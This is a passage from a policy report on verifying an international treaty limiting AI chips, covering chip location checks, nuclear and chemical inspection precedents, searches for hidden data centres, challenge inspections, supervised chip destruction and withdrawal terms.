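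These provisions would give treaty inspectors better records of where a chip went when it left the factory, but much less information about where it is a year later. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, was meant to fill that gap. As introduced, it would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location, starting 180 days after the bill became law. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip was somewhere it shouldn't be.

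The usual proposal for checking location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds must come from within

(10 × 200) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Malaysia but not in China, since even Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. The smuggler could, however, extract the key and leave it on a small computer in Singapore, so the method is only as reliable as the chip's protection of its key. The method also requires the chip to reply. If a chip stops replying, it may have broken, its owner may have disconnected it, or it may be in use on a secret project.

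Nvidia has its own tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the committee was already in use to detect and prevent smuggling. A voluntary system like this could make a treaty's records of honest owners' chips more accurate. Rival governments would be unlikely to accept its data as evidence on their own, because the system belongs to an American company, and China might well suspect that it did more than report locations.

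### Reconstructing what a country made before anyone was counting

Accounting for chips under a treaty would begin several years after the chips started to spread. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem twice in the early 1990s, with very different results.

South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the Agency an inventory of its nuclear material that autumn. It did not disclose that it had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart until President F. W. de Klerk announced this in March 1993. The inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium a plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, had produced from 1978 until it closed in 1990. They had the plant's operating records, could question the people who had run it, and could measure the uranium left behind. Early calculations showed an apparent discrepancy in the amount of uranium-235, the isotope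 used in bombs, and the inspectors went back through the records to explain it. By September 1993 the Agency had concluded that the plant's probable output was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared.

"Consistent" allows for some error. Outside analysts have estimated the plant's output at very roughly a tonne, and South Africa's bombs used about 55 kilograms each, so an error of 5 or 6% would equal the uranium in one bomb. The Agency's confidence came as much from South Africa's behaviour as from the arithmetic. The government had given up the weapons by choice and let inspectors go wherever they asked.

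North Korea submitted its first declaration in May 1992. It said that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples from the equipment and waste at Yongbyon, the site of its reactor. One isotope in plutonium decays slowly into another element, americium, and chemically separating the plutonium removes the americium. The Agency's laboratories could therefore date the separation by measuring how much americium had built up since. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

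That showed that the declaration was false, but not how much plutonium was missing. When the Agency asked in February 1993 to inspect two sites it believed held more waste, North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The following year it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed most of the remaining evidence of how the reactor had run.

Chips have dates of manufacture, which inspectors can use much as they use radioactive decay to date nuclear material. If a government says that it last bought chips in 2025, and an inspector finds one made in 2026, the declaration is wrong. As in North Korea, the inspector still wouldn't know how many other such chips there were.

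For most countries, the records of chip production are better than those the IAEA had in South Africa. TSMC, the memory makers and the server companies have few reasons to help a foreign government hide its purchases, and their records can be checked against one another. The main exception is the chips China makes itself. Companies don't keep production logs forever, so governments that might want such a treaty in a few years could ask them to start preserving their records now. This would cost little and require no agreement with other governments.

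## Searching for chips that were never declared

Other governments can use production and shipment records to estimate roughly how many chips a state has left out of its declaration, but not which buildings they are in. To find them, they have to look for what a running cluster needs: electricity, cooling, a building, suppliers and staff. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide and a search would probably find a cluster of about 10,000, but clusters of fewer than 100 would be difficult to find.

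Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split verification into three tasks: checking that declared sites comply, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as treaties cover smaller clusters, because the other two tasks involve chips that someone already knows about.

### Power, heat and size

An H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. On that basis, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The table applies the same figure to smaller numbers of chips and adds the ratings that Scher and colleagues give each method in Appendix D of the MIRI draft. These ratings are for one country checking on another.

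| H100s in the cluster | Power | Same as this many average US homes | Satellite and aerial images | Power monitoring | Interviews and human intelligence | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 108,000 | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 10,800 | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 1,080 | Somewhat useful | No rating | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
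| 100 | 130 kW | 108 | No rating | No rating | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 21 kW | 17 | No rating | No rating | Somewhat useful | Very useful |

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, so analysts studying satellite images look for cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a cluster of 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, but needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building stands out. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container and can be cooled by a type of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

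In the best public test of satellite detection, Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Four misses are weak evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that one open study can't establish the smallest site that an intelligence agency could find. Their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is hiding chips, they don't think anyone can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the top of that range would be hard.

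The search gets harder every year because newer chips do more work with the same power. Scher and Thiergart put the improvement at about 1.6 times per watt each year. Ten megawatts runs about 7,700 H100s today, but after two years of such progress it would run new chips equal to almost 20,000. The newest sites already use less power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 megawatts and 1.11 million H100-equivalents, or 0.85 kilowatts each, compared with about 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 in the ten-megawatt example.

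Electricity records have a similar lower limit on the size of site they can reveal. Worldwide, there are probably between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but millions of customers use around 100 kilowatts. Unlike most offices and shops, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10,300 megawatts, an average of 75 each, so a steady 50-megawatt load may have nothing to do with AI.

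Foreign analysts also need the power company's help to see these records, and a government could generate its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply up to a few hundred megawatts, more than enough for 100,000 chips. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about finding sites that use the public grid, because satellites can detect the transmission lines, and burying the lines would be slow and also visible. They suggest that inspectors visit every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre.

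### Permits and purchases

Researchers already find large data centres using public information. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI used land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment to investigate one Meta site, a mixture of tents, rented space and ordinary data halls. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips this way, although it looked only for the biggest sites. It could name the owners of 15.7 million chips, or 78%. An investigator can therefore often identify a chip's owner without knowing where the chip is.

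A government building a secret site wouldn't publish a permit, but it would still have to buy transformers, chillers and generators. *AML for AI as a Verification Mechanism* proposes monitoring such purchases much as banks watch for money laundering, so that investigators could spot preparations for a large training run before it starts. This approach is promising for sites of tens of megawatts, which need specialised equipment, but it would be nearly useless for a 130-kilowatt site, whose owner could order everything from an ordinary building supplier.

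For small clusters, it makes more sense to trace the chips. CNAS (2025) suggested that the US Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies work together to find out where smuggled chips are and who moved them. Appendix D also recommends that police pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips, and rates such stings very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Few governments would let foreign agents run stings on their territory, so a country's own police would usually have to run them. They might catch a criminal gang or a rogue company, but a state won't run a sting against its own secret project.

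### Interviews and whistleblowers

In a 2025 RAND-led report, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use equipment in or beside the chips. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence, which matter most for hidden sites because nobody can attach a monitoring device to a chip they haven't found. They consider satellite images a less robust supplement. They see it as an advantage that states could start using the last three layers soon, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

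Inspectors would have a manageable list of people to interview first. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. The draft lets inspectors interview these researchers and track where they work, so inspectors would notice if a group of them suddenly changed jobs without explanation. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly guessed that their countries were working on an atomic bomb. A cluster also needs electricians, cooling engineers and hardware suppliers, who have less reason than the researchers to keep quiet.

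A simple calculation shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which comes to 95% for 300 people, 10% for ten, and 2% for the two technicians who might look after 16 chips. If the state chooses people who are ten times less likely to talk, the figure for 300 people falls to 26%. Appendix D rates whistleblowers very useful at every size down to 16 chips, and this looks too optimistic for the smallest clusters.

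Article X of the draft gives whistleblowers strong protection on paper. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers, officials and researchers, along with their families and close associates. States may not sack, prosecute, threaten or imprison them for reporting in good faith, and confidentiality agreements can't prevent such reports. Whistleblowers can report anonymously to the Coalition Technical Body, and members must offer them asylum and safe passage. Mistreating a whistleblower violates the treaty. Scher and colleagues added these rules because they found nothing comparable in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the inspection system built on it.

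Whistleblowers are hard to protect because the government that has to protect them is also the one running the secret site. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. In Syria, the people who knew about the hidden chemical weapons mostly talked after the government fell. Asylum helps those who can leave the country first. Scher and colleagues also considered paying whistleblowers, but left this out of the text because it might look like bribing citizens to betray their country.

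### How much could stay hidden

The two large verification reports of 2025 are fairly hopeful overall. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI work. The Oxford report, Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, even under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. But that conclusion relies partly on installing special-purpose monitoring hardware inside data centres, which requires knowing where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed both reports and six other proposals and found that they did not assess how well detection would work as clusters get smaller. Appendix D partly makes this assessment, but its ratings have only two grades and no probabilities.

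The AI Futures Project has since made a numerical estimate. It assumes a capable Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before a deal, and an equally capable American effort to stop it. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A*. Of today's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents, that would be 50,000 to 700,000. The project's median of 1.5 million is larger because its scenario is set later, when there are far more chips.

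This estimate is less certain than its decimal point suggests. One of the scenario's authors wrote that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remained. The author also noted that the median doesn't yet account for the chance of detection. This omission matters because 700,000 H100s would need about 910 megawatts. To stay below 10,000 chips per site, China would need at least 70 secret sites, each with its own power supply and staff, and a single worker who talked could expose any of them.

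Whether such a project would defeat a treaty depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. A cluster of 700,000 H100s would pass the MIRI draft's ban threshold in 24 minutes. Plan A's designers worry about a longer-term threat, that a hidden project could improve its own AI until it gains a decisive military advantage. Astral Codex Ten reports their calculation that this would take more than a decade with 1.5% of the world's chips. Plan A could therefore still achieve its aim despite a hidden project large enough to defeat the MIRI draft.

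The nuclear record is somewhat encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems. These systems detected the few serious attempts at cheating that we know of, although weaker earlier systems missed some. The record necessarily leaves out any violation that nobody detected. Nuclear inspectors also have an advantage that chip inspectors won't have, because enrichment and reprocessing leave traces of uranium and plutonium that a laboratory can find years later. Cooling equipment may remain after AI chips are removed from a room, but it doesn't show that the chips were there.

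### Challenge inspections, and who can block them

Eventually someone has to go and look. The MIRI draft borrows challenge inspections of suspicious sites from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but changes the most important rule:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a request | Three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, within 12 hours; accuser and accused have no vote | Any member of the Executive Council, which starts with the United States and China; no deadline |
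| When inspectors get in | Within 108 hours of reaching the country, after at least 12 hours' notice | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision |
| Who chooses the inspectors | The OPCW's Director-General, from a standing list | Accuser and accused must both approve them |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each state |

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention between 1997 and July 2025. Governments asked for improvised missions instead, including in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. This is probably partly because a government that sends inspectors to the wrong building is publicly embarrassed and may face a request in return.

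Disuse has also left gaps in the preparations for inspections. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not named the airport or border crossing where inspectors should arrive, 20 had not supplied usable visa information, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Any of these gaps could delay a team that is supposed to arrive at 12 hours' notice.

The draft's 24-hour rule is an improvement for large sites. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes, and officials from another member may search any vehicle that leaves while the inspectors are on their way. A van could carry two servers, with 16 chips between them, but it would have to get past the search. However, the 24 hours begin only when the Council calls for the inspection. If the United States suspected that a Chinese military base held undeclared chips, China would sit on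 the body considering the request, so it would know about the request from the start.

China could then veto the request, and either power could use its veto to protect an ally as well as itself. A refusal would be some evidence that a country was hiding something, as North Korea's was in 1993, but North Korea was defying its inspectors, whereas a veto under the draft would be lawful. A veto would also be ambiguous, because a government might want to keep foreigners out of a base for reasons unrelated to AI.

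The accuser could still use its own intelligence services, which the draft protects by banning deliberate concealment and interference with other members' satellites. Article XII would also let a member with credible evidence sabotage or attack AI hardware as a last resort, without the Council's prior approval. As written, the draft would therefore let a suspected great power veto an inspection but not an air strike, although a treaty meant to keep the peace should make inspections easier than attacks.

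The simplest fix would be to restore the Convention's rule that the accused has no vote. In a council of two, only the accuser would then vote, so the United States and China could each inspect the other whenever they liked, up to the yearly limit. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty worked similarly. For its first three years, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year with no veto, though only at listed sites. The United States and China may be unwilling to accept the same right over unlisted sites, which may be why Scher and colleagues chose consensus. Without that right, though, the draft's challenge inspections would work mainly against smaller countries.

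The limit of 20 challenge inspections a year would then matter a great deal. In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from seismologists, and each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept. The limit of 20 is a similar judgement. China would need almost seven years to inspect all 137 American cryptocurrency mines if each required a challenge inspection. If one of 300 suspicious buildings held a secret cluster and inspectors chose at random, they would have a one-in-fifteen chance of finding it in a year. If an informant or a purchase record had narrowed the list to 40, the chance would be one in two.

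## Destroying or disabling chips under supervision

Under the MIRI draft, a chip permanently leaves the register only when inspectors certify its destruction. Until then, broken, surplus and retired chips count as working chips (Article V, paragraph 7). States may destroy AI chips only under oversight and by a method the Coalition Technical Body has approved. Nobody may salvage or resell parts without the Body's express permission.

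If dead chips count as working ones, a repair shop with 20 burnt-out H100s holds more than 16 H100-equivalents, and its government would have to declare it as a covered chip cluster. That is probably a good thing, because a repair shop is an obvious place to collect chips that everyone else believes are gone. But the rule also applies to chips outside clusters, and the draft's definition of an AI chip can include gaming hardware. Read literally, the rule could put a country in breach when someone throws away a dead graphics card. The annex would need an exemption for small consumer hardware.

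### Iraq's secret bonfire

A treaty that limits chips may also forbid states from destroying them on their own, because a state that destroys something in private can't prove it afterwards, as Iraq found with its weapons in the 1990s.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and give them up under the supervision of a new inspectorate, UNSCOM. The inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy any record and photograph anything, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). Iraq declared some of its weapons and hid the rest. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, and admitted this only in March 1992.

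Iraq declared 48 operational missiles but hid another 85, and it declared none of its biological weapons, according to an UNSCOM briefing to the Security Council (UNSCOM 1998, republished by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies 2008). Iraq kept no written or visual records of the destruction. It explained in 1997 that "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody".

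UNSCOM had to reconstruct events from debris and old aerial photographs. Iraq claimed that 15 special warheads had arrived at Nibai on the evening of 8 July 1991 and that its forces had destroyed them the next day. It produced a document to support this, but a photograph taken on 9 July showed no warheads and no destruction. Iraq also claimed to have destroyed some missile launchers at Bismayah in July, and for six years it coached witnesses to repeat this. When photographs contradicted that claim too, Iraq changed the date to October. At some sites Iraqis had moved pieces of wreckage, removed them or planted new ones. Other Iraqi accounts turned out to be true, so inspectors couldn't dismiss everything Iraq told them.

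UNSCOM (1999) listed the secret destruction among three Iraqi actions that had seriously harmed its work. The British Iraq Inquiry records that, primarily because of this destruction, UNSCOM never accounted for about 16,000 unfilled munitions and 550 filled with mustard agent. The inspections ran until 1998 and resumed in 2002, though many Security Council members had expected them to last perhaps a year. The unexplained gaps in the accounting became part of the case for invading Iraq in 2003. In 2004, the US-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

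A government could easily make the same mistake with chips. If it crushed 50,000 of them as a goodwill gesture a week before a treaty took effect, factory and shipping records would still show that it had received them, and its rivals couldn't tell whether the missing chips had been destroyed or moved to a secret data centre. Governments that are serious about negotiating should therefore ask owners to keep their dead chips until inspectors can count them.

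### What a destruction certificate would need

Scher and colleagues leave the contents of the certificate to a future annex. To convince a suspicious rival, it would need at least the following:

| Entry | What it would record | The trick it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Chip type, serial number and, if the chip still works, a reply signed with its built-in key | Handing over a worthless chip in place of a good one |
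| Witness | Inspectors from at least two rival states, with the date, place and video | A state vouching for itself |
| Method | The machine used and the size of the largest fragment | Smashing the circuit board but sparing the processor |
| Residue | The number of processors and memory stacks that went in, and samples of what came out | Removing parts between the count and the shredder |
| Register entry | The serial number, struck off and linked to the certificate | Claiming credit twice, or putting the chip back into use |

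Broken chips are the hardest to identify. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can identify themselves with a signed reply, like the one proposed for checking location, but a dead chip can't. The inspector would have to rely on its printed label, and a state could put a working chip's label on a piece of scrap and keep the chip. Inspectors could X-ray dead chips to check their design, and they should be suspicious of any site where chips fail much more often than elsewhere.

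The residue is also harder to check than it is for chemical weapons. An H100's processor is a piece of silicon of about 814 square millimetres that weighs roughly 1.5 grams. If someone took ten processors from a truckload of servers, weighing the residue would not reveal the missing 15 grams. Inspectors would have to watch technicians remove the processors from the boards, count them, and then shred them. The US National Security Agency requires storage chips that held secrets to be reduced to fragments of about two millimetres. That standard would cut an H100's processor into about 200 pieces, which nobody could reassemble.

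At the failure rate estimated earlier, a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents would lose about 3,000 a day to permanent faults. If owners also replaced everything every five years, the average would be 27,000 a day. Inspectors couldn't watch chips being destroyed in thousands of data centres, so owners would have to store failed and replaced chips under seal and send them in batches to a few approved plants, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention confines destruction to a few sites.

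### Repair and salvage

Broken AI chips are worth repairing. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were fixing Nvidia chips that US rules barred from China. One firm could repair up to 500 a month, for a small fraction of the price of a new chip. That is up to 6,000 chips a year, enough for 375 hidden clusters of 16 chips each. A treaty that removed chips from the register as soon as they failed would create a legal supply of unregistered chips that could be repaired and used.

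The ban on salvage has a similar purpose. Even when a chip's processor no longer works, its memory may be the scarcest part needed to build another chip. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Chinese buyers had got around American limits on high-bandwidth memory by importing it weakly soldered to cheap processors, so that they could easily remove it and use it elsewhere. Chinese workshops have also moved the processors of gaming cards onto new boards with twice the memory.

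The draft's ban on reuse covers all "components from such hardware", including a server's fans, cables and power supplies. Shredding those would waste money without making anyone safer. The Coalition Technical Body could give blanket permission to reuse them and keep the ban for processors, memory and the boards that connect them.

### Four ways to put chips out of use

Destruction is the most drastic way to stop a state from using its chips. The alternatives leave the hardware intact and differ mainly in how quickly the state could use it again. The table below uses the example of 100,000 H100s, which could complete the 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run from the first section in about 26 days.

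| Method | What it takes to undo | Cost to the owner | Time until the state could finish the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powering off under seal | Breaking the seals and restoring power | Lost income while the chips lose value | About four weeks |
| Remote disabling | Defeating the lock | Lost income, plus new or modified chips | Four weeks plus however long the lock holds |
| Removal abroad | Getting the chips back from the host country | Shipping and new buildings, but use over a network can continue | Four weeks plus recovery or replacement |
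| Destruction, with chip factories running | Buying new chips | The full value of the chips | Four weeks plus delivery, probably months in total |
| Destruction, with chip factories dismantled | Rebuilding the industry | The chips and the factories | A decade or more, by Scher and colleagues' estimate |

Powering chips off is the easiest method to verify, because an electricity meter would reveal any serious use. Seals and cameras could detect what the meter misses. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras in place around the world.

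Leaving chips idle is expensive, though. If $3 billion worth of H100s lose their value evenly over five years, switching them off costs the owner about $600 million a year, plus lost profit.

Scher and colleagues mention two kinds of remote disabling as possible additions to their draft. With a mutual kill switch, American and Chinese officials could each send a signal that permanently shut down the other's clusters. With a licensing system similar to Plan A's, every new chip would need regular approval from several states to keep running. Licensing seems much more robust, because a state that wanted to break out could block a shutdown signal by cutting a cable, but doing the same to a licensed chip would block the approvals it needs to run.

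*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using firmware updates and operating licences to restrict chips after manufacture, but neither method would do much about existing chips, whose owners can decline to install an update. Scher and colleagues hope that technicians could retrofit existing chips within one to two years if inspectors were already tracking them.

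Moving chips to a third country, such as Mongolia in Plan A, is the least wasteful option because owners could keep using their chips over a network. The host could confiscate or destroy the chips if the owner's government left the treaty. The weakness is that a small host country might not dare to seize hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars from a great power, or be able to keep it afterwards.

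### Whether to destroy working chips

Scher and colleagues would keep working chips in use. David Krueger disagrees because he expects monitoring to fail. In *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, he argues that a state with monitored chips can renounce the treaty and start misusing the chips at once. If it only needs to adapt an existing model, or run one in a forbidden way, other states may have days or even seconds to react, instead of years.

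Krueger also argues that a treaty permitting some AI work would lead to endless disputes. The parties would have to agree on which computations are allowed, and a state could break a forbidden task into permitted pieces. If a shipment of chips disappeared, China would have to take America's word that it was lost. Most of these disputes would not arise in a world without AI chips.

One weakness of destruction is that hidden chips are worth more when nobody else has any. Krueger partly concedes this in his earlier post, where he writes that the effort "is bound to miss something". A state that hid 1% of today's world stock would have 500,000 H100-equivalents. Under the MIRI draft, its rivals would still have tens of millions to respond with, but after global destruction they would have none. A reader of Krueger's later post raises a related objection that a halt would leave AI development to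 rogue actors and secret projects instead of companies that the public can watch.

Destroying only some of the chips might look like a sensible compromise, but the arithmetic is discouraging. The example training run takes about 2.6 million chip-days. If the United States still has 72% of the world's AI computing power, it has roughly 36 million H100-equivalents. After destroying 90% of them, it could in principle finish the run in

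2.6 million ÷ 3.6 million ≈ 0.7 days.

Stretching the training run to two years would mean leaving only about 3,600 chips, or one in ten thousand. A dangerous model might need a hundred times as much training, in which case destroying 90% of the chips would leave a breakout time of about ten weeks. That is still far short of the two to three years that *AI Breakout Time*, a post from September 2026, proposes as a minimum.

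The post takes its approach from the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. It would limit chips and permitted models together, so that states could keep more chips if they gave up their best models. The target breakout time is deliberately generous because an estimated three years might turn out to be one. Basing limits on breakout time is more sensible than picking a percentage, but the post doesn't explain how to calculate it for a given combination of chips and models.

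### Who would lose most, and who would pay

China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, or about 5 million H100-equivalents on the same assumptions. If both countries destroyed all their AI chips, the United States would give up seven times as much hardware as China, along with its lead. Krueger expects the United States to be the main obstacle for this reason. China might also object, because most of the companies that could rebuild the industry are in the United States or countries friendly to it.

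Replacing today's stock of chips would cost roughly $660 billion to $880 billion, of which the American share is $475 billion to $635 billion. In 2024 Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the price of a Blackwell chip at $30,000 to $40,000. One such chip, the B200, counts as about 2.3 H100s, so each H100-equivalent costs between $13,000 and $18,000. Used chips are worth less than new ones, but these figures leave out the buildings, the power equipment and the profits that owners expected.

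How much to compensate private owners would be contentious, because a treaty banning large training runs would already have reduced what the chips could earn. Krueger suggests buying out the companies and paying anyone who hands in an unrecorded chip, perhaps well above its market price. A generous reward could bring in many smuggled chips, but it would work only after production had stopped, because otherwise dealers could buy new chips and sell them to the government at a profit. It would not bring in chips that a government was hiding itself.

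### Waiting for chips to wear out

A cheaper alternative is to limit production and let existing chips age. A cap stricter than the optional one in the MIRI draft would shrink the stock without destroying working chips.

How fast it shrank would depend on how long chips last. Scher and colleagues estimate that they last "only a few years". Since January 2025, Meta has spread the cost of its servers over five and a half years, while Amazon has cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI hardware is changing quickly. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two to three years would be more realistic.

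Even a complete halt in production would take surprisingly long to have much effect, because most chips are new. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year until the halt and every chip retired at age *L*, the share of the stock still in use after *t* years would be

(1 − 2.5^−(*L* − *t*)) ÷ (1 − 2.5^−*L*).

| Years after production stops | Stock left if chips last three years | Stock left if chips last five years |
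|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 million | 50 million |
| 1 | 45 million | 49 million |
| 2 | 32 million | 47 million |
| 3 | 0 | 42 million |
| 4 | 0 | 30 million |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Even this is probably too optimistic. Owners usually retire chips because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. After a halt there would be no newer ones, so owners would keep their old chips until they broke. If about 2% failed permanently each year, the stock would take some 30 years to halve, although failures would probably become more common with age. A treaty that relied on attrition would therefore have to require owners to destroy each chip on a set date. It should also count replacements in H100-equivalents, since swapping each H100 for a B200 would more than double a site's capacity.

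### What a departing state would owe

Article XV of the MIRI draft gives a departing state 12 months either to move all its covered chip clusters abroad, into custody that the Executive Council approves, or to make them permanently inoperable. The same applies to equipment for making advanced chips, which the draft defines as those at the 28-nanometre level or better. If South Korea withdrew, it would have to give up or permanently disable the Samsung factories that make phone processors.

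Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. Under Article XVI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that withdraws must give 90 days' notice and state the events that led it to leave. The draft copies the Convention's grounds for withdrawal, which are extraordinary events that endanger a country's supreme interests. The most likely such event is the discovery that a rival is cheating. If the honest state then withdrew, it would have to disarm just as it learned that its rival had not.

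The duty would be especially hard to enforce against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The MIRI draft has the Executive Council approve custody, whereas Article XV of the book version assigns this to an international agency. The MIRI draft doesn't suspend the seat of a member that has given notice, so either country could veto every proposed destination for its own chips. It could still make them inoperable, but nobody could compel it to do so except through sanctions or the use of force under Article XII.

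North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 is a discouraging precedent, because the Security Council took no action until the country tested a bomb three years later. Since then the problem of withdrawal "has languished", as Ford puts it in the *Fletcher Forum*, despite many proposals. A state that kept 100,000 H100s could complete the example training run 14 times during the notice period. Requiring chips to have licences that expire, or keeping them in a third country, would give the remaining members some power over a departing state without its cooperation, but these measures would have to be in place before it decided to leave.

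## Converting facilities and materials to permitted use

Owners lose less under a treaty that lets them keep what they have in a harmless form. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state turn a weapons plant into a civilian one, and between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. The AI equivalent would be to let data centres keep running models but make them unable to train large ones. This could be done in several ways, but most would be much easier to undo than converting a weapons plant or diluting uranium.

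### From weapons plant to drug factory

A state that wants to convert a plant applies to the OPCW's Director-General, normally within four years of joining. Under the OPCW's Verification Annex, the application must justify the conversion on economic grounds, name every chemical the plant will make or use, and list which equipment the state will keep and which it will destroy. Inspectors visit within 90 days. The Executive Council then makes a recommendation and the Conference decides. If any member objects, up to 90 days of consultations take place before the decision. A two-thirds majority is enough, so no single state has a veto. Work can't begin until the state and the OPCW have agreed how inspectors will check the plant.

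The state must destroy all the specialised equipment and remove any features that distinguish the buildings from an ordinary chemical works. The converted plant may never handle the Convention's most tightly controlled chemicals, and the state needs the Council's permission to make any other highly toxic chemical there. For ten years, inspectors can enter at any time, look at everything and take samples anywhere. After that, the Council decides which checks continue.

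Libya's plant at Rabta, about 120 kilometres from Tripoli, is an example of a disputed conversion. According to NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*, the German firm that played the main part in building it told suppliers their goods were for a pharmaceutical plant in Hong Kong. American and German intelligence sources believed that Rabta had made about 30 tonnes of mustard agent by March 1990. That month Libya announced that a fire had destroyed the plant, but satellite photographs showed little damage. Libya later claimed to have turned it into a real drug factory, which Western governments also rejected.

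When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it asked permission to convert two factories at Rabta to peaceful use. The deadline for conversions had passed in 2003, so the members changed the annex to give late joiners up to six years, as OPCW's *Technical Change to Chemical Weapons Convention Enters into Force* (2005) explains. The Conference's decision, OPCW's *Request by the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004), set a useful standard by requiring that the factories be "no more capable of being reconverted" than any other peaceful facility.

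Libya had to destroy the weapons equipment in one factory, but it persuaded the other members that the equipment in a second had played no part in the weapons programme and could stay, according to WMD Junction's *Destroying Libya's Chemical Weapons*. By June 2006 the contractor expected to finish in September 2009 at the earliest, yet Libya let a deadline of July 2008 pass without warning the OPCW or asking for more time. Rabta eventually made medicines. Inspectors visited two converted plants in Libya in 2024, OPCW (2025) reports, about 15 years after the contractor had expected to finish.

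### Turning warheads into reactor fuel

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The share is 4 to 5% in reactor fuel and about 90% in weapons uranium. Downblending mixes weapons uranium with blendstock, which is uranium with a much lower share of uranium-235, until the mixture is suitable only for reactors.

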